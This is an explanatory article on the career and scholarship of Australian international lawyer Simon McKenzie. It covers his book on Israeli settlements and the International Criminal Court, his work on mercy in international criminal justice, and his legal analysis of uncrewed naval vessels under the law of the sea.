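# Simon McKenzie: career and writing in international law

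## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Simon McKenzie is an Australian legal scholar who works on international humanitarian law, international criminal law and the military use of new technology, especially partly autonomous vehicles and weapons. He began as a commercial lawyer in Melbourne, held research posts at two courts, and completed a doctorate at the University of Melbourne in 2018. He then joined Law and the Future of War, a research group at the University of Queensland (UQ) in Brisbane. Records from August 2024 onwards list him at Griffith University, also in Queensland, but UQ's own pages still list him under two different titles.

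International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all. An attacker may aim only at military targets, must take feasible care to avoid harming civilians, and must hold back if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the military gain. Defenders also have duties, such as keeping military installations away from civilians where they can.

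When someone breaks these rules, two kinds of responsibility can follow. The law of state responsibility attributes soldiers' acts to their state, which must stop the breach and make good the damage. International criminal law allows courts to try individuals for war crimes and other international crimes. A conviction usually requires proof of what the person knew and intended. A treaty called the Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague to hold such trials. If soldiers shoot their prisoners, the state may owe compensation and the soldiers may go to prison, and neither outcome rules out the other. A state can also be responsible when no individual is guilty, for instance if its forces failed to check a target properly but nobody meant to hit civilians.

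### Training and early career

The University of Queensland's staff profile, *Dr Simon McKenzie*, gives the fullest account of McKenzie's early career. He graduated from the University of Tasmania in 2011 with a combined degree in arts and law, taking first-class honours in law. Later that year he was admitted to practise in Victoria and started work at a large commercial law firm in Melbourne, which the profile does not name.

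The profile gives no dates for the several posts that followed, so their order is only partly clear. McKenzie was a researcher at the ICC, assisting the Special Adviser to the Prosecutor on international humanitarian law. The Prosecutor's office investigates and brings the court's cases, and its special advisers are outside experts in particular fields. The job involved both humanitarian law and international criminal law, since a war crime is a serious breach of humanitarian law for which an individual can stand trial.

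He also taught at Melbourne Law School, at least partly while writing his doctorate. His author page on *Pursuit*, the University of Melbourne's research news site, describes him as both a Senior Fellow in the Melbourne Law Masters and a PhD candidate, so he was teaching there before 2018. The doctorate was in international criminal law, the field of his later book on Israeli settlements and the ICC.

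McKenzie also worked at the Supreme Court of Victoria, where he completed a major research project on how the court had managed expert evidence in the Kilmore East bushfire proceedings. The University of Queensland describes the case as the largest class action in Victoria's history. In a class action, one claimant sues on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The Kilmore East fire was one of the Black Saturday fires of February 2009, and litigation over a fire of that size depends heavily on experts who can explain how it started and why it spread. The court has to decide how many experts to hear, in what order, and how a judge without their training should choose between them when they disagree.

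The reports from this project date from 2016. McKenzie also wrote about the subject for a general audience in a Pursuit article, "Black Saturday: The lessons of expert advice", which drew lessons from the case for later hearings. Six years later, he and Eve Massingham, a colleague from the Queensland group, published a book chapter on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated). The chapter also concerned technical knowledge in the courtroom. It discussed the role in international criminal trials of weapons reviews, the legal checks that states make of new weapons before using them.

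McKenzie's last job before Queensland was as a policy officer in the Victorian Department of Justice and Community Safety. His team was responsible for reforming the criminal justice system to respond better to family violence. His UQ profile still lists domestic criminal law among his research and teaching interests.

### Law and the Future of War

UQ's profile gives no starting date for the research fellowship, but other evidence suggests 2019. McKenzie and Massingham presented a joint paper that year on whether weapons reviews affect criminal liability, at an Australian workshop on international criminal law. In December 2019, according to UQ's list of his works, he spoke in Melbourne on military uses of maritime autonomous devices. The bookseller Abbey's carries an author's note for his book on the settlements, *Disputed Territories and International Criminal Law*, that already lists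 him as a research fellow in the group.

Rain Liivoja, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, led the group. Liivoja trained in law at Tartu in Estonia and at Helsinki, and held posts at both universities and at Melbourne before coming to Queensland. The group's page at the University of Queensland, in a version from November 2026, shows six people:

- Rain Liivoja, Professor and Director of Research of the law school
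- Damian Copeland
- Eve Massingham, Honorary Senior Research Fellow
- Tim McFarland
- Simon McKenzie, Honorary Fellow
- Lauren Sanders, Adjunct Associate Professor

Universities generally give honorary and adjunct titles to people whose main job is elsewhere, so by that date the page was probably closer to a list of people associated with the group than a staff roster.

The University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems* gives the group's purpose as "to ensure legal and ethical standards in the use of autonomous military systems". The group worked with governments in Australia and abroad. According to the article, a small circle of government and military lawyers settled the laws of war fifty years ago, but people from outside the armed forces, including Liivoja, now take part as well.

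Most of the group's research concerned autonomous systems. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* lists the group's output under six headings, three of them on autonomy: autonomous military platforms, autonomous weapons and weapons review, and autonomous military systems generally. The other three are cyber operations, spectrum management (how users share radio frequencies) and military bioscience. Military bioscience was close to Liivoja's own work, since he held a fellowship from 2018 to 2021 to study how international law applies to enhancing or degrading soldiers' physical and mental performance. The range of topics for students was wider. The University of Queensland's *Supervision and teaching* lists supervision on the law governing the use of force, the law of armed conflict, arms control, international criminal law, and human rights law as it applies to military operations.

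The group published most of its work as journal articles and book chapters, and most of its research papers came with a short policy brief. McKenzie's study of whether a vessel with nobody on board counts as a "ship" under the law of the sea was the third in the group's research paper series, dated August 2020 in the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) record. After the 2019 paper, he and Massingham co-wrote an article on protecting civilians when armed forces operate against digital infrastructure (2021), the chapter on weapons reviews (2022) and an article on AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States (2023). One article from these years dealt only with Australian law. Published in 2022 in the *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies*, it covers how automated and autonomous technology affects the Australian Defence Force's compliance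 with workplace health and safety laws.

The defence sector funded at least part of this kind of research. The University of Queensland's *Professor Rain Liivoja* lists a past grant from the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre for a "Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems", which ran from 2019 to 2024. Cooperative research centres are Australian partnerships between industry, universities and government, and this one existed to develop autonomous technology for defence. It also published some of the resulting work, including McKenzie's article for non-specialists, *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles*, which appeared on the centre's blog, Game-Changer, and on the university's site. The group was therefore studying the legal limits of a technology with money from a body set up to develop it. This is common in applied research and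 is not evidence of slant, but readers of the publications may want to know about it.

### The podcast and the journal

McKenzie and Sanders edited and produced the group's podcast, also called *Law and the Future of War*, in which they interviewed specialists in technology, law and military affairs. In one episode, McKenzie interviewed Liivoja about how the law of armed conflict deals with new technology. They discussed the history of that law and how pragmatism shaped it, then autonomy in weapons, human enhancement and cyber operations.

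UQ's law school published the series until July 2024, when the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security took over. The podcast stayed among much the same people. Liivoja is a director of the institute and general editor of its online portal on the legal review of weapons, and he and Copeland wrote its report on a March 2025 expert meeting in Geneva about reviewing autonomous weapons. The series has 95 episodes according to the institute's page, *Law and the Future of War*, which still credits Sanders and McKenzie as editors and producers.

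McKenzie also appears to hold an editorial post at the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*. He signed its editorials in 2025 and 2026 with Jennifer Maddocks and Tamer Morris. Russell Buchan, Emily Crawford and Liivoja signed them in 2024, and Crawford's author note on Abbey's page for *Public International Law* describes her as co-editor of the journal. If the co-editors sign the editorials, McKenzie probably became one around the start of 2025, although his UQ profile lists the editorials without mentioning that title.

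The University of Queensland credits McKenzie with 45 works between 2014 and 2026, but its catalogue includes talks and editorials as well as research. It also lists one chapter twice, possibly because the second entry misspells the title. McKenzie wrote that chapter, published in 2025, with Samuli Haataja on responsibility for autonomous cyber operations. Of the twenty most recent entries, eleven are separate articles and chapters. The rest are four conference presentations, three editorials, one book review and the duplicate.

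### Current post and research grant

Sources disagree about where McKenzie works now and in what capacity. In order of date, the evidence is as follows.

- **August 2024:** ARDC gave Griffith University as his current organisation. Its record draws on ORCID, a system in which researchers have a personal identifier linked to their work, and it warns that the information may be out of date.
- **2025:** Griffith's online repository took in McKenzie's *Mercy and International Criminal Justice*, an article from that year. University repositories mainly hold the work of their own staff and students.
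- **March 2026:** A directory of grants, in the entry CivicGraph's *The laws of war and the use of decision support systems* (2026), had McKenzie leading a research project at Griffith.
- **May 2026:** AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, described him as a Senior Lecturer at Griffith Law School and its Deputy Head of School (Learning and Teaching). It put the UQ research fellowship in the past.
- **November 2026:** UQ's staff profile still called him a Research Fellow, while the page for Law and the Future of War called him an Honorary Fellow.

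McKenzie's link with Griffith is fairly well supported, since several independent pages spanning nearly two years agree on it. His rank there is less certain, because both Griffith titles come from AcademicJobs alone. He could hold an honorary fellowship at UQ alongside a salaried job at another university, but the "Research Fellow" entry is harder to reconcile with the rest. Its list of works extends to a conference in July 2026, yet its biography mentions no post after the fellowship, so the biography may be out of date. UQ's two pages give conflicting titles for him, and neither mentions Griffith.

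The Australian Research Council, the federal agency that supports much of the country's university research, funds the Griffith project through its Discovery Projects scheme. The project concerns decision support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. AcademicJobs gives the grant number as DP260101863 and the term as 2026 to 2028, and lists McKenzie as a chief investigator with Liivoja, Sanders and Copeland. CivicGraph gives no grant number and lists only McKenzie, as lead, but its closing date of 31 December 2028 fits the same term. The two pages give different amounts for the grant, one more than six times the other. Neither page is an official record of the grant, so the amount remains unconfirmed.

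All four investigators on the AcademicJobs list also appear on the page for Law and the Future of War, so the new project continues their earlier collaboration at a different university. McKenzie and Liivoja presented a paper on the project's subject at the annual conference of the Australian and New Zealand Society of International Law in Wellington in July 2026.

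## Israeli settlements, the International Criminal Court and mercy

Before he turned to military technology, McKenzie mainly studied whether the ICC could try the people responsible for Israel's settlements in the West Bank. Israel captured the territory from Jordan in the 1967 war, and Israeli civilians have since built towns there with their government's support. Routledge, which published McKenzie's book on the subject, says over 600,000 settlers now live in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, while McKenzie has used a figure of 750,000.

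His interest goes back at least to September 2014, when he gave a workshop paper in Sydney called "Does International humanitarian law apply to the West Bank?" The University of Queensland catalogue lists further papers from the next three years on crimes that continue over time, group liability for transferring a population, and land in occupied territory. All of these became topics in *Disputed Territories and International Criminal Law*. McKenzie was a doctoral student for at least part of this period, so the book probably grew out of his thesis. However, his published biographies give the field and year of the doctorate but not the thesis title, and neither Routledge nor McKenzie's own summary describes the book as a version of the thesis.

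The bookseller Wildy dates the hardback to November 2019. A month later Fatou Bensouda, then the ICC's Prosecutor, said the evidence justified investigating both Israelis and Palestinians for alleged war crimes. In *Could the Rome Statute apply to those responsible for the Israeli settlements*, an online summary of the book, McKenzie called the settlements one of the most consequential parts of that investigation.

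McKenzie examines two war crimes, transferring an occupier's population and appropriating property. He interprets both under Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, which requires judges to construe crimes narrowly, not extend them by analogy, and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. This rule reflects the principle of legality, under which a court may punish people only for acts that were already crimes when they committed them. McKenzie argues that judges who are open about how they interpret the law can better justify their choices.

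An invented example shows how the steps of the book fit together. Suppose that in 2016 an Israeli minister approves a plan for 300 houses on public land in the West Bank, and the government offers buyers cheap mortgages. The first families move in two years later.

### Which law applies to the West Bank

Both crimes require an international armed conflict, which includes military occupation. McKenzie explains in the book's first chapter that this follows from where Article 8 of the Rome Statute lists them. The property crime is in a list of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, so it covers only property that the conventions protect. The transfer crime is in a second list, which also covers only international conflicts. If the West Bank is not occupied territory in the legal sense, the minister has committed neither crime.

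Most states and scholars regard the West Bank as occupied. Israel has disputed this since soon after 1967, and the dispute is about Article 2 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians. The article's first paragraph applies the treaty to any armed conflict between two parties to it. The second adds the occupation of "the territory of a High Contracting Party". Israel relies on the second paragraph and argues that the West Bank had no legitimate sovereign before 1967, so it was not the territory of any party. On the orthodox reading, the first paragraph is enough, because Israel and Jordan were both parties and fought a war, and the treaty covers any land captured in it.

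McKenzie also considers the arguments for Israel's position that it took the land in self-defence, which would make it a "defensive conquest", and that the occupation is unique and falls outside the usual categories. Some writers take a middle position and accept that the older Hague Regulations of 1907 apply but the Geneva Convention does not. That would leave the occupier with looser duties, and some argue that neither crime would then apply.

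He concludes that both treaties apply, and finds it "very difficult to imagine" ICC judges deciding otherwise. This is probably the strongest part of his case. According to The Conversation's *Settlements illegal under what law*, the text and drafting of the conventions show that they cover land whose ownership is disputed, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, rejected Israel's interpretation in 2004. The article adds that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, contains similar rules against settlements.

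### Transferring an occupier's population

Article 8(2)(b)(viii) makes it a crime for an occupying power to transfer, "directly or indirectly", parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies. McKenzie considers this the most obvious basis for a prosecution over the settlements. The difficulties concern coercion, state support and timing.

Nobody forces the families in the example to move. The Levy Committee, which the Israeli government set up in 2012, read the underlying Geneva rule as aimed at forced transfers, and Diakonia's *Litigating Settlements* (2021) treats the committee's findings as Israel's position. McKenzie answers that the crime does not require coercion. Opinio Juris' *Prosecuting Settlements as War Crimes and Crimes Against Humanity* (2020) supports him, citing a 1958 commentary on the Geneva Convention that describes the rule's purpose as preventing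 states from colonising land they occupy. The rule would do little to serve that purpose if it exempted settlers who moved willingly.

The drafting history also supports McKenzie. Ronen (2017) notes in *Taking the settlements to the ICC* that the settlements influenced the drafting of the Rome Statute and gave Israel a reason to reject it. DAWN's *Settlements Are the Engine of Israel's Forever Occupation and a War Crime* argues that settlement was already a war crime under international law before the 1998 Rome negotiations.

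McKenzie requires some support from the state. Transport and housing would be direct support, while tax concessions and other benefits, including the cheap mortgages in the example, would be indirect. However, *An Unlikely Day in Court* (2018) concludes that the ICC's jurisdiction differs fundamentally between direct and indirect transfer, partly because Israel is not a member of the court, and that it could be limited to direct transfer. If it were, a prosecutor would have to show that the minister did more than make moving cheaper.

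Timing is the hardest of these questions. The ICC can only try crimes committed after it gained jurisdiction. Palestine joined the Rome Statute on 2 January 2015, after lodging a declaration that accepted the court's jurisdiction from 13 June 2014. Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Palestinian Accession to the Rome Statute*, notes that the declaration was the second of its kind. If the crime continues for as long as the settlers stay, the court could try officials who helped to maintain much older settlements. If it happens only when people move, the court could consider those settlements only where new residents arrive.

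Finding no clear answer in the text or its history, McKenzie applies the principle of legality and prefers the narrower reading. That reading includes the families who move into the new houses in 2018 but excludes a family that moved to the next hill in 1995, even if it still lives there.

### Appropriating property

The property crime in Article 8(2)(a)(iv) has more elements. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

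- the accused appropriated property that the Geneva Conventions protect
- the appropriation was extensive
- military necessity did not justify it
- the accused acted "unlawfully and wantonly"

McKenzie concentrates on the word "unlawfully". To decide whether the minister took the land unlawfully, a judge has to look at the law of occupation, which McKenzie argues is too imprecise for a criminal trial. Much of it reflects nineteenth-century ideas about property. The main problem is usufruct, a principle that lets an occupier use public land and take its "fruits" as long as the substance remains. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines usufruct as a right to enjoy another's property without destroying or wasting it, and says it covers public buildings, real estate, forests and farms.

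The principle works well for a forest, where an army can sell some timber and leave the forest standing. Its limits are much less clear on open land where the occupier builds 300 houses. The minister's lawyers could argue that the land is still there and that a later government could remove the houses. The prosecution could answer that permanent homes for the occupier's own citizens leave nothing for the owner to get back. The prosecution's answer seems better, but the principle does not settle how much change is too much, especially after more than fifty years of occupation. McKenzie thinks this uncertainty makes the crime much harder to prosecute than the transfer of population.

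Older case law offers limited help. Decisions collected by Case Matrix Network use "pillage", "plunder" and "spoliation" for overlapping offences. They treat plunder as covering every form of unlawful appropriation in armed conflict for which individuals are liable, but a judge must still decide which appropriations are unlawful. A case about private land would probably be easier, because the Hague Regulations forbid an occupier to confiscate it and McKenzie's criticism is mainly about public property.

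### Holding individuals responsible

Even if the settlement meets every element of a crime, the court must still find an individual responsible for it. Under what the ICC calls common purpose liability, several people can commit a crime together, but only someone who makes an "essential contribution" is a principal, or main perpetrator. Anyone who contributes less is an accessory.

Israeli governments of different parties have supported the settlements, and McKenzie thinks most of the population does too. If the minister in the example had refused to sign, a colleague or successor might well have approved the plan. The same could be true of everyone else involved, so the court might find many accessories and no principal. McKenzie argues that the court should adopt a more flexible test.

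*Israeli Settlements in the West Bank, a War Crime* concludes much more confidently that the Prosecutor will easily establish the criminal responsibility of the leaders who organise settlement policy. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Government decisions are often public, so it may well be easy to prove who made them, whereas McKenzie is concerned with how to classify what each person did. His proposal for a looser test is somewhat at odds with his strictness about the crimes themselves, since it would favour the prosecution. He could reply that Article 22(2) governs the definitions of crimes, while the ICC's judges developed the "essential contribution" test themselves and can revise it.

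The minister might also say that he sincerely believed the plan was legal, as successive Israeli governments have maintained. McKenzie takes this possibility seriously and discusses it as a defence of mistake of fact. The Opinio Juris post *Moreno-Ocampo Needs a Remedial Criminal Law Course* (2015) rejects a similar argument by Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the ICC's first Prosecutor, who had emphasised the reputation of Israel's Supreme Court. According to the post, a mistaken belief that settlements are legal is no defence, even if it came from that court.

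The two positions are partly compatible. Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not excuse people for not knowing that their conduct is a crime, but it does excuse a mistake that removes the state of mind the crime requires. The definition of the transfer crime does not mention lawfulness, so a belief that the plan was legal would probably not help the minister. The definition of the property crime does mention it, and the law on public land is unclear, which may be why McKenzie considers the defence particularly likely in property cases.

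A trial would also face obstacles that the book leaves aside or mentions only briefly. McKenzie notes in his summary that the ICC might decide that Palestine is not a state, or that it cannot try citizens of countries outside the Rome Statute. The court also does not try people in their absence, and an Israeli leader is unlikely to surrender. Kontorovich (2014) had already examined the jurisdictional hurdles to a settlements case in *When Gravity Fails*. Ronen, however, sees no difficulty with complementarity, the rule that the ICC leaves a case alone if national courts are genuinely dealing with it. Israeli law does not prohibit establishing settlements, so there would be no national prosecution for the ICC to defer to.

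McKenzie thinks the exercise is useful even if no trial ever happens, because it shows how hard it is to turn the duties that humanitarian law places on states into crimes that individuals can commit. For example, the text of the transfer crime describes something that "the Occupying Power" does, but the defendant would be one official. States can tolerate vague duties and argue about them for decades, but a criminal court has to tell a defendant what the rule was, and under the principle of legality it cannot fill gaps in the rule to the defendant's disadvantage.

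### Reception and later rulings

There is little published reaction to the book. The University of Queensland's *Online book launch* announced that Tim McCormack would launch it, though a launch is not an independent assessment. McCormack was then Special Adviser on international humanitarian law to the ICC's Prosecutor, a post McKenzie had once assisted as a researcher. The notice gives the date as Tuesday 11 August, which fits 2020.

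Mosaic's *What Does International Law Say about Settlements in Occupied Territory* (2020) introduces Eugene Kontorovich's review of two recent books on disputed territories, both of which side against Israel. McKenzie's book fits that description and may be one of the two, but the description alone does not establish this. Kontorovich objects that nobody has ever applied the law in question to any country except Israel, a basic problem that he says the authors overlook. If he is right, this is good evidence of selective enforcement and leaves judges with little practice to guide them, but it does not by itself show that McKenzie has misread the text.

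Both international courts have since ruled on questions that matter to his argument. In February 2021 a chamber of the ICC decided by majority that the court's territorial jurisdiction extends to Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Prosecutor opened an investigation the next month. Israel later challenged the court's jurisdiction, and in April 2025 the ICC's appeals judges sent the challenge back to the lower chamber to decide again. The arrest warrants issued in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, concern the war in Gaza. As of mid-2025 the ICC had announced no charges over the settlements.

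In July 2024 the ICJ concluded, in an advisory opinion that is not formally binding, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful. It found that Israel breaches the Fourth Geneva Convention both by transferring settlers and by maintaining their presence, and that its land policies conflict with the Hague Regulations. The opinion strongly supports McKenzie on the first step, the application of occupation law, and makes the rules on land look somewhat less uncertain than he suggested. But the ICJ was deciding what a state must do, so the opinion does not settle when an individual commits either crime, or whether the transfer crime continues after people have moved. Justice in Conflict's *Courts in Conversation* (2025) examines how the two courts relate now that both are dealing with the same situations, including Gaza.

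### Mercy for people the court convicts

McKenzie returned to the subject of the ICC in 2025 with "Mercy and International Criminal Justice", an article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. It is about whether there are good reasons to be merciful to people after conviction, while the book dealt with what must be proved to convict someone.

In the abstract, McKenzie describes mercy as treating perpetrators with "kindness, compassion and leniency, particularly in punishment". He accepts that the idea is uncomfortable, since international criminal law holds people accountable for the most serious harms by punishing them. But ordinary criminal justice allows for mercy, and he takes this as a reason to look harder for a justification at the international level. He suggests that mercy can help ensure that perpetrators are treated as fellow human beings and help a court account properly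 for their individual circumstances.

He also says that asking what place mercy should have helps to clarify how international criminal law differs from domestic law in its processes, purposes and rationale. The abstract does not specify who should show mercy, at what stage or to which prisoners. The question could already arise when ICC judges review a sentence, which they must do once the prisoner has served two-thirds of it, or 25 years of a life sentence. The court's rules let them consider worsening health or old age.

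## Uncrewed vessels and the law of the sea

After the settlements book, McKenzie turned to uncrewed naval craft. Operators ashore steer some by remote control, while others rely partly on their own software. In *When Is a Ship a Ship?*, McKenzie (2020) asked whether these craft fit the categories of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). States negotiated that treaty in the 1970s and early 1980s, when uncrewed ships were not a realistic concern.

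UNCLOS divides the sea into zones and gives coastal states more control the closer a foreign craft comes to their shores. Ships and vessels have rights to travel through these zones, including the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Only warships, a narrower category, may exercise belligerent rights in wartime, such as attacking the enemy, enforcing a blockade, and stopping and searching merchant ships.

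McKenzie reads UNCLOS more freely than the Rome Statute. In the settlements book, the principle of legality led him to read crimes narrowly, but that principle has little bearing on UNCLOS, which mainly governs relations between states. In the abstract that ARDC reproduces, he presents the convention's categories as suited to "evolutionary" interpretation, which lets the meaning of a treaty's terms develop over time.

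Suppose the Australian navy sends an armed, 40-metre uncrewed craft through the Strait of Malacca, with naval officers at a base in Western Australia steering it by satellite link. A week later Australia is at war, and the officers order the craft to fire on an enemy frigate. The size is realistic. According to the University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms*, the US Navy's Sea Hunter is also 40 metres long and sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew in 2019.

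### Passing through the strait

The Strait of Malacca runs between Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and its sea lanes are so close to land that an uncrewed Australian navy craft needs a navigational right to use them. UNCLOS gives that right to ships but doesn't define "ship". If the craft is not a ship, it has no clear legal right to be in the strait, and in a crisis the navy may not have time to reroute it. Malaysia could then treat the craft as an intruder even though Australia believed it was entitled to be there.

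McKenzie argues that both remotely controlled and autonomous craft are "ships" under UNCLOS. States designed the convention as a constitution for the ocean, with a very broad scope, and he infers that its basic terms should be broad too.

*From technology to law*, a later article on sea drones, rejects McKenzie's view of warships but agrees that uncrewed craft can be vessels. None of the treaty definitions it examines requires people on board, and several states already classify uncrewed surface craft as vessels. But Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* describes the question as still debated among legal scholars.

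RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, takes a contrary view, citing Article 94 of UNCLOS as requiring ships to have crews. That article obliges the state whose flag a ship flies to ensure, among other things, that the ship has a qualified master and a suitable crew, but it does not define a ship. A freighter that sails without a qualified master breaches the rules but is still a ship. Article 94 may therefore make it hard for Australia to operate the craft lawfully, but it does not show that the craft falls outside the treaty's navigational rights.

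The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea requires that a human be able to take over a ship's steering immediately in dense traffic, which is normal in the Strait of Malacca. In an article for the University of Queensland, McKenzie said it was unclear whether remote control would meet this requirement. Some safety rules do not strictly bind naval vessels, but he noted that many states follow them as a matter of policy.

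He returned to the subject in a book chapter about the territorial sea. McKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Ocean Technology and Navigational Rights*, argued that uncrewed craft can exercise the rights of passage there "without any real difficulty", provided that designers plan for them. A craft must be able to switch off some sensors, because passage is not "innocent" under UNCLOS if the ship is gathering intelligence on the coastal state. It must also be able to travel on the surface, as submarines must in the territorial sea. The coastal state should be able to communicate with the craft, or at least find out whom to contact with a question or complaint.

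### Firing on the frigate

Using force raises a harder question, because UNCLOS does define a warship. Under Article 29, it is a ship that:

- belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality
- is under the command of an officer whom the government has commissioned and whose name appears on the service list
- is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline"

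The craft in the example belongs to the navy and can carry its markings, and an officer ashore may well count as its commander. The main difficulty is the requirement for a crew. In 2020 McKenzie thought it would be harder for uncrewed craft to meet the definition of a warship than that of a ship. He had a fuller answer by February 2024, when he wrote about the problem for The Conversation.

McKenzie concludes that the legal definition of a warship exists to keep legal violence in the hands of states, and was not written to reserve rights for crewed ships. He accepts that on a plain reading a vessel without people cannot be a warship and must stay out of the fighting. But he traces the definition to the nineteenth century, when states wanted to distinguish their warships from privateers, private vessels that governments licensed to attack enemy shipping. A commissioned officer and a disciplined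 crew showed that the state controlled the ship.

On that reading, the Australian craft qualifies because naval personnel operate it under military discipline. If the navy had hired a private company to run it, the craft would not qualify, even with company staff on board. This exclusion is consistent with the rule's purpose of preventing privateering.

*From technology to law* starts from the same history but reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats a warship as an expression of its state's sovereignty and argues that a crew on board distinguishes a warship from an armed hull. It accepts that the commander can be ashore, but not that the crew can. That distinction is difficult to defend, because Article 29 does not say "on board" about either of them, and operators at a naval base serve in the same chain of command as sailors. Still, "manned" most naturally suggests people on the ship.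 McKenzie's reading better explains why the rule exists, but it requires a court to depart from the ordinary sense of the word.

If uncrewed craft are not warships, *From technology to law* would classify those that can use force as weapons, similar to mines and torpedoes. States would have to review them before use. The article also suggests a future rule requiring an uncrewed craft to disable itself within an hour of losing contact. This would be modelled on a 1907 treaty, which requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving its operator's control.

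This classification would matter less to the attack on the frigate than one might expect, because Australia itself would still have belligerent rights and could use the craft as it would use a torpedo. Ukraine reportedly sank several Russian vessels with its MAGURA V5 sea drones in 2024, and there seems to be no public evidence that it has registered the drones as ships or called them warships. Australia could not use the craft alone to enforce a blockade or to stop and search merchant ships, although with nobody on board the craft would barely be able to inspect cargo anyway.

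An uncrewed craft classed as a weapon would lose more in the strait, because *From technology to law* concludes that a weapon has no navigational rights. That conclusion fits poorly with the paper's view that an uncrewed craft can be a vessel. UNCLOS gives the right of innocent passage to the ships of all states, whether or not they are warships, so a naval ship that did not meet the Article 29 definition of a warship should still have that right.

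The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, takes a position between the two. It accepts that autonomous and remotely operated craft may be warships but classes expendable boats packed with explosives as weapons. *From technology to law* correctly objects that Article 29 contains no such distinction, but a boat built to blow itself up is more like a torpedo than a patrol ship.

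### Command without a commander on board

The command requirement is older than UNCLOS. A 1907 Hague convention applied it to merchant ships that states converted into warships, and the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, which never became a binding treaty, applied it to military aircraft. A commissioned officer must command a warship, but any member of the armed forces may command a military aircraft. The requirement helps determine the legal status of the craft. It is separate from command responsibility, which is a commander's criminal liability for crimes by their forces.

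In *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020) treated command as one of the unanswered questions about autonomous military technology. They gave their answer in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie 2022), where they asked whether the command requirement limits how far a vessel or aircraft can act on its own.

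They followed the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They began with the ordinary meaning of "under the command", but armed forces have understood the phrase in various ways. Its context and the purpose of the treaties were also inconclusive, so they turned to the drafting history and to what states have done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the test is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

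If so, there is little reason to require the commander to be on board. *From technology to law* also supports this, since none of the definitions of command it considers requires the commander and the craft to be in the same place.

The amount of autonomy the rule allows depends on the mission. Suppose the Australian craft's commander has ordered it to patrol an area, track submarines and keep clear of fishing boats, and its software takes over when the satellite link fails. The craft would still be doing what the commander wanted if it changed course to follow a submarine, but not if it rammed a trawler. One mistake presumably does not end command, since a crewed warship remains a warship when a sailor disobeys an order. The test is only useful if the commander's intent is specific enough to compare with what the craft does, because almost anything the software did would be consistent with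 a very vague order.

*From technology to law* argues that a craft that makes all its own decisions has nobody in command, because software cannot be a commissioned officer. Under the test in the 2022 article, the commander can still be the human who sent the craft on its mission, and the software, like an autopilot, does not need a commission.

### Surveillance and trespass

In *Autonomous Technology and Dynamic Obligations* (2021), McKenzie considered military surveillance in another state's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state has rights over fish, oil and other resources there, while other states keep their freedom of navigation. States disagree about how much military activity that freedom covers. Brazil, for example, declared that UNCLOS does not authorise military exercises in the zone without the coastal state's consent.

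Uncrewed craft could greatly increase surveillance. A Wave Glider, one of the smaller types, is just over three metres long and travels at 1.3 knots. The craft also make it harder to tell surveillance from scientific research. Marine scientific research requires the coastal state's consent, whereas the United States and others maintain that military surveillance does not. UNCLOS does not define marine scientific research, and an instrument that measures water temperature can help both an oceanographer and a submarine hunter. The legal difference depends on the purpose of the voyage, which a coastal state cannot tell by looking at the craft.

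This kind of uncertainty has caused a diplomatic incident. In December 2016 China seized a US glider in the South China Sea, near the Philippines. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* says the USNS *Bowditch* had launched it for oceanographic research, but China accused the United States of reconnaissance.

States operating in the zone must also have "due regard" to the coastal state's rights. McKenzie calls this obligation "dynamic" because what it requires changes with the circumstances. An officer who sees fishing nets ahead can steer around them, but an uncrewed craft's software has to recognise them and respond appropriately. He concludes that states will have to equip uncrewed craft to communicate something about their identity and mission, and to respond to the coastal state's economic and environmental interests. Navies may resist this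 because a surveillance craft is less useful if it announces its purpose, but a craft could identify itself as a naval vessel without revealing exactly what it was listening for.

In a 2023 article in the *Nordic Journal of International Law*, McKenzie examines what a state may do to an uncrewed craft or aircraft that enters its territory to spy. Because these devices have no crew to be killed or captured, states may take more risks in sending them, and states that find them seem more willing to seize or destroy them. Sovereign immunity normally protects one state's military property from another state's enforcement powers. McKenzie argues that uncrewed devices have this immunity but can lose it through their conduct, including by trespassing. The state whose territory the device entered may then enforce its law against it, by force if necessary.

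His argument for immunity does not depend on whether the craft is a ship. In 2020 he warned that a craft that failed the ship test might not be entitled to immunity, but the 2023 article bases immunity on the device being military property in non-commercial use. The ship test would still matter for the craft in the Strait of Malacca. If it failed, it would have no right of passage, so it would be trespassing in the territorial sea and Malaysia could seize it. The 2016 incident is different because an exclusive economic zone is not a state's territory. Unless China could show that the glider was in its territorial waters, McKenzie's argument would not justify the seizure.

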